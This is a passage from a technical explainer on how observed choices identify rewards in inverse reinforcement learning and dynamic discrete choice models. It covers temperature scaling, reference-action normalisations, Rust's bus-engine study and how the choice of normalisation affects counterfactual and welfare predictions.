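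If the analyst assumes that tastes are the same in both data sets, the ratio of the two temperatures is identified, because one set of coefficients must be a multiple of the other. Davis, Burton and Kragt describe models that do this for groups of respondents. *The Generalized Multinomial Logit Model* (2010), by Denzil Fiebig and colleagues, goes further by letting both tastes and the amount of noise differ between consumers, so that all of one person's weights can be larger or smaller together. Davis and colleagues cite a warning by Stephane Hess and John Rose that even a model that includes both kinds of variation may be unable to separate them. That seems right to me arithmetically, because a consumer who cares twice as much about everything has the same coefficients as one who is half as noisy.

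Psychologists face the same problem when they fit softmax models to how people learn from rewards. *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* (Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues, 2013) reanalysed 392 sessions of a task in which correct answers to one of two pictures earned money more often than correct answers to the other. People who reported more anhedonia, a reduced ability to feel pleasure, had a lower "reward sensitivity". The model has no separate temperature, so on its own a lower sensitivity could also mean noisier choices. The model also estimates how much weight people gave to the instructions, which provides a possible check. More noise would shrink both weights in proportion, whereas a loss of pleasure should shrink only the weight on rewards.

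The choice of unit can even reverse a finding. In one reanalysis in *The interpretation of behavior-model correlations in unidentified cognitive models* (van Maanen and Miletić, 2020), an association between people's timing skill and how fast they gathered evidence changed sign when a different parameter served as the unit. The two results are compatible because one describes speed relative to noise and the other describes speed relative to the amount of evidence a person requires. Van Maanen and Miletić recommend writing the unit next to the estimate, as car makers do with kilometres per litre.

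### When there is almost no noise

If the reward gap between A and B stays at 1 while the temperature τ falls, the person chooses A more consistently. At τ = 1, she takes A 73 percent of the time. At τ = 0.1, the log-odds are 10 and she takes it 99.995 percent of the time. At τ = 0.01, the log-odds are 100, and B is so unlikely that no practical record of her choices would include it. As τ approaches zero, the log-odds go to infinity for every positive gap, so a noiseless agent's choices reveal only which option is better.

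Even when choices are noisy, a finite record may show the same option chosen every time. A thousand choices of A over B in a row rule out reward gaps below about 5.8τ at the 95 percent level, where τ is the scale of the noise, but they set no upper limit on the gap. *Preference Learning with Response Time* (Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis, 2025) shows that when the reward is a weighted sum of features, the error in estimates made from choices alone grows exponentially with the size of the reward.

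### What would set the unit

Analysts often fix the reward of one action at zero, for reasons given in the next section. This sets the origin but not the scale, because multiplying every reward by k leaves that zero unchanged. Similarly, the freezing point of water sets zero on the Celsius scale, but a second fixed point is needed to set the size of a degree.

A known difference in reward would determine the noise scale τ. If the log odds of choosing A over B are 1.386 and A is worth exactly 5 euros more than B, then 1.386τ = 5 and τ is 3.61 euros. When choices have later effects, the known difference has to be between two whole courses of action that begin in the same state. The difference in immediate reward alone would not be enough, because for any τ the observer could find state values that fit both that difference and the observed choices.

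Dividing the commuter's weights by her weight on money also fixes the scale. Her rewards and the noise are then both in euros, and her temperature is 1/0.20, or 5 euros. Comparing her with another commuter in euros requires assuming that a euro matters equally to both, which is doubtful if one is much richer.

An analyst could also measure the noise in a different kind of choice. If a person picks the cheaper of two otherwise identical tickets 88 percent of the time when the saving is 2 euros, her temperature for tickets is 1 euro. Her temperature may be different when she chooses a flat.

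Some recent methods set the unit by convention. *The Missing Coefficients* (2026), a paper on adapting AI models to individual users, requires a user's reward weights to be non-negative and add up to one. Choices that give scaled weights of 2, 1 and 1 then imply a temperature of 0.25 and weights of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25, provided the comparisons vary enough to separate the features. This works well for describing one user's priorities, but it assumes that no user cares more about every feature than another does.

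*Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) collects extra data instead. Its model has normally distributed noise whose size can differ between AI responses, and comparisons alone cannot determine the joint scale of reward and noise. So it also uses the probability that a response clears each of two fixed quality thresholds, and the distance between the thresholds sets the scale. For example, if a response clears a threshold of 3 with probability 0.84 and a threshold of 5 with probability 0.16, its average reward must be 4 and its standard deviation about 1.

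### Using the time people take

People tend to decide quickly when they have a strong preference and slowly when they are nearly indifferent, so response times carry information that choices lack. The usual model is the *drift diffusion model*, in which a person choosing between A and B accumulates noisy evidence. She chooses A if the total reaches b first and B if it reaches −b first. The evidence drifts towards the better option at an average rate v, the strength of her preference. The log-odds of choosing A are 2bv, which is the logit rule with a reward gap of v and a temperature of 1/(2b). A larger b means that she waits for more evidence and makes less noisy choices.

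Choices alone reveal only the product of preference strength, v, and caution, b. In *A General Framework for Estimating Preferences Using Response Time Data*, Echenique, Fallah and Jordan (2025) also obtain the ratio v/b by dividing the average choice, with A counted as 1 and B as −1, by the average response time. An analyst can then solve for v and b. For example, if Ana and Carl each choose A 80 percent of the time, but Ana takes 0.6 seconds on average and Carl takes 2.4, then v and b are both 0.83 for Ana, while v is 0.42 and b is 1.67 for Carl. Ana's preference is twice as strong as Carl's, but they choose A equally often because Carl is twice as cautious.

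Echenique and colleagues tried the method on an experiment in which people chose between money sooner and money later. They fitted the model to 100 choices per person and predicted 40 more, with an average error rate of 6 percent. Adding response times to the choice data improved the predictions and gave higher discount factors, so people looked more patient.

An analyst also has to subtract the time spent reading the options and pressing a key from the measured time. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that response times can reveal the order of people's preferences if the noise is symmetric, but that predicting relative choice probabilities requires a stricter assumption about the noise.

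The model still requires a choice of unit. The calculation for Ana and Carl sets the variance of both people's evidence noise to 1 per second. According to *Systematic Parameter Reviews in Cognitive Modeling*, researchers typically fix the corresponding noise parameter at 0.1 or 1, and the value is arbitrary. Multiplying the drift, the boundary and the standard deviation of the noise by the same number changes neither the choices nor the response times. If Carl's evidence were twice as noisy as Ana's, his preference would be as strong as hers.

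## How does fixing the value of one action give a unique reward?

With τ set to 1, the recorded choices still leave one unknown in each state, the state value V(s). An analyst can find all of these values by fixing the reward of one action in every state, usually at zero. That action is the *reference action*, a₀, which machine learning researchers often call an anchor action.

Suppose that we know π, P, γ and τ, and that the agent takes every action with positive probability. Then exactly one reward function produces π and has r(s,a₀) = 0 in every state.

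Rawat and Rust make uniqueness plausible by counting. The policy leaves |S| degrees of freedom undetermined, and one condition in each state supplies |S| equations to fix them. Matching counts do not guarantee a unique solution, because some equations may be redundant. The theorem therefore still needs a proof, which Kang gives in three steps.

### The proof

The first step uses the log-odds again, this time of each action against the reference action:

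Q(s,a) − Q(s,a₀) = τ log(π(a|s)/π(a₀|s)).

Economists call this formula the *Hotz–Miller inversion* because it inverts the logit rule, which turns values into probabilities. Once Q(s,a₀) is fixed, the formula gives every other action value in the state.

The second step finds V, using two expressions for Q(s,a₀). The logit rule gives Q(s,a₀) = V(s) + τ log π(a₀|s). Since the reference action earns nothing now, its value also equals the discounted value of what follows, γE[V(s')|s,a₀]. Setting the two equal gives

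V(s) = γE[V(s')|s,a₀] − τ log π(a₀|s).

The equation no longer contains the unknown rewards or the log-sum, so it is linear in V. Like the soft Bellman equation, it has exactly one solution because its right-hand side is a contraction. Averaging V over next states cannot increase the largest error in a guess of V, and multiplying by γ shrinks that error.

In the third step, V gives Q(s,a₀), the log-odds give the other action values, and the definition of Q gives the rewards:

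r(s,a) = Q(s,a) − γE[V(s')|s,a].

By Cao, Cohen and Szpruch's theorem, any choice of state values yields a reward that produces π, so this reward does too. The reference action only determines which state values to use.

The fixed reward does not have to be zero. Kang, Yoganarasimhan and Jain (2026), in *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL*, assume only that the analyst knows the reward of one action in each state, and the action can differ between states. The analyst adds this known reward, g(s), to the right-hand side of the equation for V. They also restrict the result to states that the agent can reach under its own policy, because a record contains no data about other states.

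### The two-state agent

The agent stays with probability 0.8 in state 1 and 0.5 in state 2, with γ = 0.5 and τ = 1. We take "stay" as the reference action. Staying leaves the agent in the same state, so V(1) = 0.5V(1) − log 0.8 and V(2) = 0.5V(2) − log 0.5, which give V(1) = 0.446 and V(2) = 1.386.

The value of staying in state 1 is therefore 0.5 × 0.446 = 0.223. Switching is worth 1.386 less, or −1.163. Switching leads to state 2, which has a value of 1.386, so its reward is −1.163 − 0.5 × 1.386 = −1.856. In state 2 both actions are worth 0.693. Switching there leads to state 1, so its reward is 0.693 − 0.5 × 0.446 = 0.470.

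If "switch" is the reference action instead, each state's equation contains the other state's value: V(1) = 0.5V(2) − log 0.2 and V(2) = 0.5V(1) − log 0.5. The solution is V(1) = 2.608 and V(2) = 1.997, so the reward for staying is 1.081 in state 1 and 0.305 in state 2.

Each reward function is unique under its own condition, and both produce the same choices. They differ in which state is better and which action in state 2 has the higher reward.

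Only the formulas with logarithms depend on the shocks being Gumbel. A different known distribution would change the inversion and the difference between V(s) and Q(s,a₀). With independent standard normal shocks, for example, staying 80 percent of the time implies a gap of 1.190 between the action values, rather than 1.386. If the reward for "stay" is fixed at zero, the rewards for switching are then −1.597 and 0.406. The ratio of their sizes is 3.93, compared with 3.95 under the logit rule, so in this example changing the distribution does little more than rescale the rewards.

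Magnac and Thesmar had to fix the future value of the reference action as well as its present reward, because they study short records. Their data end before the agent's decision problem does, so the value of the remaining periods can't be recovered from the data. In the infinite-horizon problem here, next period's problem is the same as this period's, so the equation for V determines that value.

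### What the recovered numbers measure

As noted earlier, staying in state 1 for ever has an identified advantage of 1.856 over switching once and then staying in state 2. If staying always earns zero, only the switch can earn a nonzero reward, so its reward must account for the whole difference.

In general, the recovered reward of action a in state s is the gain from taking a once and the reference action from then on, compared with taking the reference action from the start. The choices identify this gain, whatever the agent's true rewards are, because both courses of action begin in the same state. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* writes the normalised reward as an advantage function, the machine learning term for such a gain.

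The recovered rewards equal the agent's actual rewards if the reference action earns what the analyst declared. Suppose the cyclist's true rewards are 1 for riding a smooth bicycle, 0 for riding a worn one and −1 for servicing. If the neighbour declares that servicing earns zero, he recovers 2 for riding a smooth bicycle and 1 for riding a worn one. Every reward is then too high by exactly 1, and adding the same constant to every reward does not change her choices. The error is the same for every reward because servicing earns her −1 in both states.

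If he instead sets the reward for riding to zero in both states, he gets rewards of −1.18 for servicing a smooth bicycle and 0.64 for servicing a worn one. The 0.64 is how much she gains, starting with a worn bicycle, by servicing it once and then riding for ever rather than only riding. Treating it as a measure of her tastes would wrongly imply that she enjoys paying a repair bill and taking the bus when her bicycle is worn.

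This may explain why the literature describes the assumption so differently. Kang calls it a normalisation, not a restriction, because the model can still fit every policy that gives each action nonzero probability. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous" because a wrong value for the reference action gives wrong rewards even when the model fits perfectly. Both descriptions are correct. Whether the wrong rewards spoil a forecast depends on the forecast, as the next section explains.

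### Where the condition comes from

*Optimal Replacement of GMC Bus Engines* (Rust, 1987) studies the decisions of Harold Zurcher, who ran maintenance for the bus company in Madison, Wisconsin. Each month, for each bus, Zurcher either kept the engine or replaced it with a rebuilt one. The state x is the mileage since the last replacement. Keeping the engine costs c(x), which covers fuel, maintenance and the goodwill lost when a bus breaks down. Replacing it costs RC for the work plus c(0) for running the replacement engine, and resets the mileage to zero.

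Across the fleet, Zurcher replaced engines at anywhere from about 82,000 to 387,000 miles, which no fixed mileage limit could produce. The shocks represent other things that might have affected his decisions, such as a driver reporting that a bus was running well or the shop having no free bay.

Replacement is a natural reference action because it leads to the same future whatever the old engine was like. This follows from what Zurcher told Rust, that rebuilt engines were as good as new ones, if not better. Rust also assumed that replacement costs the same at every mileage. That could be wrong, for instance if a badly worn engine takes longer to overhaul, but people who know engines can judge it, whereas a claim about V(s) would be much harder to check.

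Rust estimated the replacement cost, RC, although Kang describes it as something the analyst specifies in advance. The theorem shows how this is possible. Rust set c(0) to zero because the general level of costs is not identified. Adding RC to every reward changes no choices, and replacing then earns zero at every mileage while keeping earns RC − c(x). The theorem recovers RC − c(x) for each x. At x = 0 this equals RC, and subtracting the value at any other mileage from RC gives the operating cost there. The analyst has still imposed as many conditions as there are states, by assuming that replacement costs the same at every mileage and setting one operating cost to zero.

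Rust assumed that operating costs rise linearly with mileage and set γ = 0.9999. He estimated the replacement cost RC at 9.76 (standard error 1.23) in units where τ = 1. According to the company's records, the average replacement cost $8,062, so one unit is worth about $826. Based on these figures, an engine with 200,000 miles costs about $87 a month more to run than a new one.

These estimates depend a good deal on the straight-line assumption. A bus with a new engine has the same future whether Zurcher keeps the engine or replaces it again, so RC is the log-odds of keeping a new engine. An RC of 9.76 means odds of about 17,000 to 1. Rust had 8,156 monthly observations with only 60 replacements, none before 120,000 miles, so he could not have estimated from observed frequencies how often Zurcher replaces a new engine. The theorem assumes that the analyst knows π(a₀|s) in every state. Where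 an action is too rare for its probability to be estimated this way, the analyst has to assume a form for the reward.

The theorem also takes γ as given, because choices alone do not identify it. Rust's results are an example. When he allowed the operating cost to be any function of mileage, the best log-likelihood was −261.641 at both γ = 0.9999 and γ = 0. With a cost linear in mileage, it was −300.25 at γ = 0.9999 and −306.64 at γ = 0, so the evidence that Zurcher looks ahead depends on assuming a linear cost.

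### Other conditions that select one reward

Some analysts, including Li, Yang and Wang in an algorithm discussed later, set the action value of the reference action to zero, Q(s,a₀) = 0. This differs from setting the reward of a₀ to zero, because Q includes future value as well as the immediate reward. It means that taking a₀ now and then carrying on as usual is worth nothing in total, even if a₀ brings an immediate gain or loss.

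Setting Q(s,a₀) = 0 is convenient because the analyst has no equation to solve. The log-odds are then the action values, and V(s) is −τ log π(a₀|s). For the two-state agent with "stay" as the reference action, V(1) = 0.223 and V(2) = 0.693. Subtracting the discounted value of the next state from each action value gives rewards of −0.112 for staying and −1.733 for switching in state 1, and −0.347 for staying and −0.112 for switching in state 2.

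If γ = 0, an action's value is its reward, so setting the reference action's value to zero is the same as setting its reward to zero. If γ > 0, the two conditions conflict wherever the agent has a real choice. Setting Q(s,a₀) = 0 makes each state's value equal to −log π(a₀|s), which is positive whenever the agent sometimes takes another action. The future value after the reference action is therefore positive, and its reward must be negative for the total to be zero.

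An analyst with no obvious reference action can require the rewards in each state to add up to zero. For the two-state agent, this gives 0.637 and −0.637 in state 1, and 0.056 and −0.056 in state 2. This condition treats all actions the same, though the rewards depend on which actions are included.

In *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*, van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus prove a theorem that covers both the reference-action condition and the sum-to-zero condition. The analyst chooses a reference policy ν(a|s) and declares the average reward under it in every state:

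Σ ν(a|s) r(s,a) = g(s), with the sum over actions.

Exactly one reward that explains the choices satisfies this. Averaging the formula for the reward over ν gives

V(s) = g(s) + Σ ν(a|s) (γE[V(s')|s,a] − τ log π(a|s)),

and the argument from the proof above shows that this equation has one solution. If ν always takes a₀ and g is zero, it is the equation for a reference action. If ν takes all actions equally often and g is zero, the rewards in each state sum to zero. The interpretation carries over too. When g is zero, the recovered reward is the gain from taking a once and then following ν, compared with following ν from the start.

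The theorem also covers conditions on the value of a policy, because fixing the value of following ν forever from every state also fixes ν's average reward in each state. Requiring that always taking a₀ has zero value from every state is equivalent to setting r(s,a₀) = 0. This differs from setting Q(s,a₀) = 0, where the agent takes a₀ once and then returns to its usual behaviour.

The reference policy can be the agent's own. *Just Classification and a Few Regressions* suggests using this in medicine, where one data set may contain doctors' decisions and another only patients' conditions and outcomes. If the same kind of doctors treated both groups, the average outcome for each condition is g(s), even though the second data set does not record the treatments. The outcomes would have to be in the same unit as the reward, so the analyst would also need to know τ. In the last column of the table,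 the two-state agent's average reward under its own policy is zero in each state.

| | r(s,stay) = 0 | r(s,switch) = 0 | Q(s,stay) = 0 | Rewards sum to zero | Own average is zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward: 1, stay | 0 | 1.081 | −0.112 | 0.637 | 0.300 |
| Reward: 1, switch | −1.856 | 0 | −1.733 | −0.637 | −1.200 |
| Reward: 2, stay | 0 | 0.305 | −0.347 | 0.056 | −0.057 |
| Reward: 2, switch | 0.470 | 0 | −0.112 | −0.056 | 0.057 |
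| V(1) | 0.446 | 2.608 | 0.223 | 1.721 | 1.046 |
| V(2) | 1.386 | 1.997 | 0.693 | 1.498 | 1.273 |

All five columns produce the same choice probabilities, 80 percent and 50 percent. An analyst with one column can calculate any other by adding the right potential, without using the choice data again.

### The machine learning version

A computer can solve the equation for V directly with two states, or with Rust's 90 mileage bands, but not when a state is a patient's history or a camera image, because there are too many states to list. *Deep PQR* (2020), by Geng and colleagues, carries out the same argument with neural networks. PQR stands for policy, Q and reward, which the method estimates in that order.

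A first network learns the policy from the recorded states and actions. The method then looks for the action value of the reference action, which satisfies

Q(s,a₀) = g(s) + γE[Q(s',a₀) − τ log π(a₀|s') | s,a₀].

This is the equation for V in another form, because Q(s',a₀) − τ log π(a₀|s') is V(s'). Deep PQR solves it by repeated regression. It starts from a guess at Q(s,a₀), computes the right-hand side for each recorded transition, trains a network to predict the result from s, and uses that network as the next guess. For state 1 of the two-state agent, with "stay" at zero and a starting guess of zero, the first three rounds give 0.112, 0.167 and 0.195, and each round halves the remaining distance to 0.223. The other action values then follow from the log-odds, and one more regression estimates the future value to subtract from each.

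The expectation in this equation is conditional on a₀, so the regression can use only data from occasions when the agent took the reference action. If the reference action is "switch", the agent takes it on only one in five visits to state 1. A good reference action therefore needs to be common as well as have a known reward, and an action with a known reward may be rare. Doing nothing often meets both conditions, but replacing a bus engine is rare. Rust could manage with 60 replacements partly because he knew that a bus starts again from zero miles after each one.

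*Just Classification and a Few Regressions* modifies the method to deal with this. It treats log π(a|s) − g(s) as an observed reward and estimates the action values of the reference policy ν under that reward, using regressions that can share information across actions. Subtracting each state's average action value under ν from its action values, then adding g(s), gives the normalised reward without a further regression. In the paper's experiments, this version was more stable than Deep PQR when the reference action was rare or there were many actions.

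## When does the choice of normalisation change a prediction?

The reference-action condition rules out no behaviour, which is why Kang calls it a normalisation and not a restriction. Rawat and Rust call it "far from innocuous" because they also consider the analyst's usual next step, which is to change something and predict how the agent would respond. *Semiparametric Identification of the Discount Factor and Payoff Function* (2025) also warns that the zero normalisation can affect forecasts, and says it is common because analysts rarely have data on rewards or values.

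Gao (2026) gives a test in *When "Normalization Without Loss of Generality" Loses Generality*. A quantity is independent of the normalisation only if it has the same value under every equivalent reward function. If its value differs, it depends partly on the analyst's choice of zero.

For a logit agent, equivalent rewards differ by c(s) − γE[c(s')|s,a] for some function c. To test a prediction, we make the same change to two equivalent rewards and check whether they are still equivalent. If they are for every c, the prediction does not depend on the normalisation.

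### Comparisons that do not depend on the zero

If the environment doesn't change, the difference between two policies' values is identified as long as they start from the same states, even if the agent would never follow either policy. This is because a potential adds the same c(s) to every discounted total that starts in state s, as we saw earlier.

Van der Laan, Bibaut and Kallus conclude in *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* that log π can replace the unknown reward for comparing policies in the recorded environment, even though it describes the agent's preferences poorly. The value of any policy under log π is its value under the true reward minus the agent's own average state value at the start, which is the same for every policy being compared.

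Take the two-state agent, starting in state 1. Under log π, its own policy earns a discounted total of −1.046, and a rule of always staying earns −0.446. If "stay" earns zero instead, the totals are −0.600 and 0. Always staying is better by 0.600 either way. (These totals count rewards and leave out the shocks, which turns out to matter below.)

Removing options also leaves predictions independent of the normalisation. A potential shifts every action value in a state by the same c(s), so it doesn't affect the odds between the remaining actions. Suppose the agent can no longer switch out of state 2. Because moving there is now irreversible, the predicted probability of staying in state 1 rises from 80 to 88 percent, whichever equivalent reward we use. The same argument applies when a website withdraws a feature or a hospital restricts the treatments it offers, and it still holds if the agent's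 temperature changes to a known new value.

### When the action no longer decides what comes next

Now suppose that both actions are available again and the agent still receives the reward for choosing "stay" or "switch", but a coin toss decides the next state. The expected future value is then the same for both actions and drops out of the comparison, so only the immediate rewards matter.

| Chance of staying | "Stay" earns 0 | "Switch" earns 0 | r = log π |
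|---|---|---|---|
| State 1, as recorded | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| State 2, as recorded | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| State 1, no way out of state 2 | 88% | 88% | 88% |
| State 1, coin toss | 86% | 75% | 80% |
| State 2, coin toss | 38% | 58% | 50% |

All three rewards fitted the original data exactly. With "stay" fixed at zero, switching in state 2 earns 0.470, so the agent stays with probability 1/(1 + exp(0.470)), or 38 percent. With "switch" fixed at zero, staying there earns 0.305, which gives 58 percent. Using log π as the reward gives 50 percent, because the predicted behaviour then never changes when only the transitions change. Setting the discount factor to zero would produce the same last two rows, so a new discount factor can make the prediction depend on the normalisation just as new transitions can.

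The disagreement could be much wider, because the forecast for state 2 can be anything between 0 and 100 percent. After the coin toss, the log-odds of staying in state 2 are 0.5 × (V(1) − V(2)), where V is the state value in the original environment, and the record is consistent with any difference between V(1) and V(2).

The observed choices still restrict the forecast. The log-odds of staying are 1.386 − 0.5 × (V(1) − V(2)) in state 1 and 0.5 × (V(1) − V(2)) in state 2. They always add up to 1.386, so a forecast that lowers one must raise the other. If other evidence shows that state 1 is at least as valuable as state 2, the agent will stay at most 80 percent of the time in state 1 and at least 50 percent in state 2. These bounds rest on a much weaker assumption than setting a reward to zero in every state.

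The neighbour has the same problem when he forecasts the effect of the cyclist's better chain. Under her true rewards, the new chain leads her to service a worn bicycle on 58 percent of Mondays, up from 47. If he sets the reward for servicing to zero, he also predicts 58 percent. If he instead sets the reward for riding to zero in both states, he predicts 38 percent, a fall rather than a rise. The resemblance to the figures in the table is a coincidence. Under this second normalisation, a worn bicycle is worth more than a smooth one, because only a worn one offers the 0.64 that he assigned to servicing it. A chain that keeps the bicycle smooth for longer therefore makes servicing less attractive.

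Setting the reward for servicing to zero was harmless, although servicing really earns −1, because the mistake only adds a constant to every reward. Forecasts of this kind only require the reference action to earn the same reward in every state, so the declared value can be wrong. Rust makes this kind of assumption when he treats the cost of replacing an engine as the same at every mileage.

### Which changes are safe

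In *Identification and Counterfactuals in Dynamic Models of Market Entry and Exit* (working paper 2013, published 2014), Aguirregabiria and Suzuki showed that the usual data cannot separate a firm's fixed cost, its cost of entering a market and the scrap value it receives on leaving. They and, independently, Norets and Tang (2014) found that behaviour is identified when a known amount is added to rewards, but generally not when the transitions change. Norets and Tang also let the distribution of the shocks be unknown, and obtained ranges for some quantities.

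Kalouptsidi, Scott and Souza-Rodrigues (2021), in *Identification of counterfactuals in dynamic discrete choice models*, extend this to almost any change an analyst might make. Write P_a for the matrix of transition probabilities under action a, and I for the identity matrix. A potential c changes the rewards of the reference action by (I − γP_a₀)c and the rewards of action a by (I − γP_a)c. The change for a is therefore A_a times the change for a₀, where

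A_a = (I − γP_a)(I − γP_a₀)⁻¹.

The matrix A_a gives the change in the reward of a that offsets a change in the reward of a₀, leaving choices the same. If only the transitions or the discount factor change, the new behaviour is identified exactly when every A_a stays the same. In the two-state problem, with "stay" as the reference, raising the reward for staying in state 1 by 1 leaves choices unchanged if the reward for switching rises by 2 in state 1 and falls by 1 in state 2. If a coin toss instead decides the next state, then to offset the same increase, the reward for switching must rise by 1 in state 1 and stay the same in state 2. The original and adjusted rewards, which implied the same choices before the transitions changed, therefore predict different choices afterwards.

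Because everything in A_a comes from the transitions and the discount factor, an analyst can check the condition before estimating any reward.

The same logic applies to changes in the reward itself. Adding a known amount to two equivalent rewards leaves the difference between them unchanged, so a fixed tuition subsidy is safe. Multiplying every reward by the same λ turns the potential c into λc, which is also safe. Adding the same number to every reward has no effect on behaviour. Kalouptsidi and colleagues consider changes that replace rewards with weighted sums of the old ones plus known amounts. They prove that, of these, only combinations of the three changes above are safe for all possible transitions.

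However, the amount must be in the same unit as the reward. With τ set to 1, the analyst cannot add a subsidy of 500 euros to the reward without knowing how many euros one unit of reward is worth, which is the problem of scale again.

Several common exercises fail the test:

- Cutting one action's cost by a percentage requires knowing the cost. The forecast is identified only if the rewards of all the other actions in that state change by the same percentage, and even then only for special transitions.
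- Giving one group the tastes of another fails if the analyst replaces the rewards of only some actions. Replacing all of them works if the two groups face the same transitions.
- A new option is safe if its reward is a known weighted average of the existing rewards, plus a known amount, and its transitions are the same weighted average of the existing transitions.

In a one-off choice all the A_a equal the identity, so the conditions on transitions disappear. Percentage changes to a single option remain unsafe.

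The wording of a question can affect whether observed choices determine the answer. Rust varied the replacement cost in his model to trace out the bus company's demand for new engines. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that Zurcher's choices do not determine this demand curve if each point represents a percentage change in replacement cost, such as a 10 percent rise, and replacement costs may vary with mileage in an unknown way. Rust's own assumptions do determine the curve, so its accuracy depends on them.

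### A subsidy that looks like a tax

Kalouptsidi and colleagues illustrate the danger with a simulated firm that decides each period whether to be active in a market. Demand is high, medium or low, and the discount factor is 0.95. The firm pays 9 to enter and a fixed cost of 5.5 in each period it is active, and it receives a scrap value of 10 if it leaves. The analyst knows the firm's choice probabilities, the demand process and the operating profit at each level of demand, but doesn't know the entry cost, fixed cost or scrap value, and has to set one of these three to zero.

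Setting the scrap value to zero is equivalent to using a potential of −10 for a firm that was active last period and 0 for one that was not. A firm then earns 10 less when it leaves. If it stays active, it also earns 10 less, but the discounted change next period adds 9.5, so the net reduction is 0.5 and the fixed cost appears to be 6. A firm that enters earns 9.5 more, which turns the entry cost of 9 into a bonus of 0.5. Setting the fixed cost to zero instead requires a potential of 110 and makes the scrap value and entry cost much larger.

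| | Truth | Scrap value set to 0 | Fixed cost set to 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry cost | 9 | −0.5 | 113.5 |
| Scrap value | 10 | 0 | 120 |
| Fixed cost | 5.5 | 6 | 0 |
| Chance of entering, low demand | 73.0% | 73.0% | 73.0% |
| The same, after a subsidy of 0.9 | 80.3% | 80.3% | 80.3% |
| The same, after a 10% cut in entry cost | 80.3% | 72.5% | 99.8% |

Ten percent of 9 is 0.9, so the two subsidies are actually identical. If an analyst set the scrap value to zero, the cost in their model is negative, so taking 10 percent off it acts as a small tax and they forecast less entry. If they instead set the fixed cost to zero, the firm in their model receives 11.35 every time it enters, so they forecast that it will leave and re-enter to collect the money. With medium demand, they predict that an active firm will stay active 0.4 percent of the time, but the true figure is 69.6 percent.

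Changing the transitions does not always make the prediction depend on the normalisation. Kalouptsidi and colleagues also made the three levels of demand equally likely in every period, and all three versions of the model forecast the same behaviour. The forecasts agree because the unknown costs depend only on whether the firm was active last period, and changing the demand process does not change how the firm's decisions determine that. Many published studies change the volatility of demand or prices in this way, and their forecasts are identified if the studies specify the form of the reward correctly. In a similar model, Aguirregabiria and Suzuki changed the transitions of the state on which the unknown costs depend, and the forecast went in the wrong direction.

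Scott's model of American farmers' planting decisions set the switching costs of leaving land without crops to zero. Kalouptsidi and colleagues later used land prices to test this assumption and rejected it. The models with and without it predicted the same long-run response of land use to crop returns, but different responses to a higher cost of replanting, such as a fertiliser tax might cause. Those responses could even have opposite signs.

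The results above apply to a single decision-maker. When firms compete, the choice of normalisation can change even the predicted response to a known additive subsidy, according to *Dynamic Games in Empirical Industrial Organization* (2021). A subsidy to one firm changes its behaviour, and its rival responds to that change much as it would to new transition probabilities.

### What a use of the reward can tolerate

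Machine learning researchers usually want a reward to compute something else from it. Skalse and colleagues apply the idea behind their ranking of data sources to these uses. They say a use tolerates an ambiguity if the result is the same however the ambiguity is resolved.

The best policy for the recorded environment stays the same if we add a potential-based term to the reward, multiply the reward by a positive constant, or shift reward among the possible next states without changing its average. Potential-based terms and such shifts also preserve the difference in value between two policies with the same starting point, but if the scale is unknown, we can recover only the sign of that difference. Forecasting a logit agent's choices at a known temperature requires the right scale, because doubling the reward without changing the temperature makes the agent's choices more consistent.

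Moving reward between next states can change predictions once the transitions change. The cyclist's reward of 1 for a week on a smooth bicycle could be replaced by 101 if the bicycle stays smooth and −99 if it wears out. With the old chain, the two outcomes are equally likely, so the average is still 1. With the better chain, the bicycle stays smooth nine times in ten, and the average becomes 81. Skalse and colleagues prove that wherever the chances have changed, such moves can give the new average any value.

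Their distinction also resolves an apparent contradiction with the 1999 theorem of Ng, Harada and Russell, which says that potential-based shaping preserves the best policies in every environment. In the theorem, a programmer adds γΦ(s') − Φ(s) to the learning agent's reward, where s' is the state the agent actually reaches, so the added term adjusts when the agent reaches different states in a new environment. An observer who recovers a reward for each state and action has only the average of this term under the old transitions, as a fixed number. To correct it for the new transitions, the observer would need to know the potential Φ, which he does not.

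### Saying who is better off

The choice of normalisation can change a conclusion about welfare even when it does not change the forecast of behaviour. Suppose all of the two-state agent's rewards double while its temperature stays at 1. Every equivalent reward implies that the agent will choose "stay" 95 percent of the time in state 1 and 45 percent in state 2. But the change in the value of state 1 is −0.79 under log π, −0.35 if "stay" earns zero and +1.82 if "switch" earns zero, so we cannot say whether the agent has gained or lost.

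The reason is that a potential c raises the state value by c before the change and by 2c after it, so subtracting leaves c. Kalouptsidi and colleagues show that welfare changes are identified if behaviour is identified and the change leaves the reward and transitions of some reference action unaltered. Welfare changes are also identified for known additive changes, even those that affect every action. In the firm example, the subsidy of 0.9 is worth 5.54 to a firm waiting outside the market when demand is low, whichever cost the analyst set to zero. The true value of the 10 percent cut is also 5.54, but the calculated value is −0.30 with the scrap value set to zero and 89.76 with the fixed cost set to zero.

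The predicted effect of removing an option also doesn't depend on the normalisation. If the two-state agent can no longer leave state 2, its value falls by 0.19 when it starts in state 1 and by 1.39 when it starts in state 2, under every equivalent reward.

Levels and percentages are harder to defend. The better chain raises the value of a smooth bicycle from 7.43 to 10.12. If a neighbour sets the reward for servicing to zero, he adds 1 to every weekly reward and therefore 10 to every state value, so his figures are 17.43 and 20.12. The gain is 2.69 in both calculations, but it is 36 percent in the first and 15 percent in the second. Gao compares such percentages with saying that a day at 11°C is 1,000 percent warmer than a day at 1°C, when the rise in kelvin is 3.6 percent. He notes that measuring changes in money can help. In the standard logit model of one-off purchases, the change in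 consumers' surplus in money depends on neither the zero nor the scale, because dividing by the weight on price removes the scale.

To say whether a rule is good for the agent, an analyst also has to decide whether the noise in the agent's choices is part of what it wants. This decision is separate from where to set the zero. For example, a rule that forced the two-state agent always to stay would raise its discounted reward, starting from state 1, by 0.600. If the shocks are real tastes, however, the rule also stops the agent from switching when it would particularly like to, and the agent loses 0.446 once the shocks are counted. Both figures are identified, but the observed choices don't settle which one to use, because the hidden-shock and entropy accounts of the noise fit them equally well.

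## What further observations can identify the reward without a normalisation?

Instead of declaring what the choices leave open, an observer can sometimes find it out by watching the same agent in another environment.

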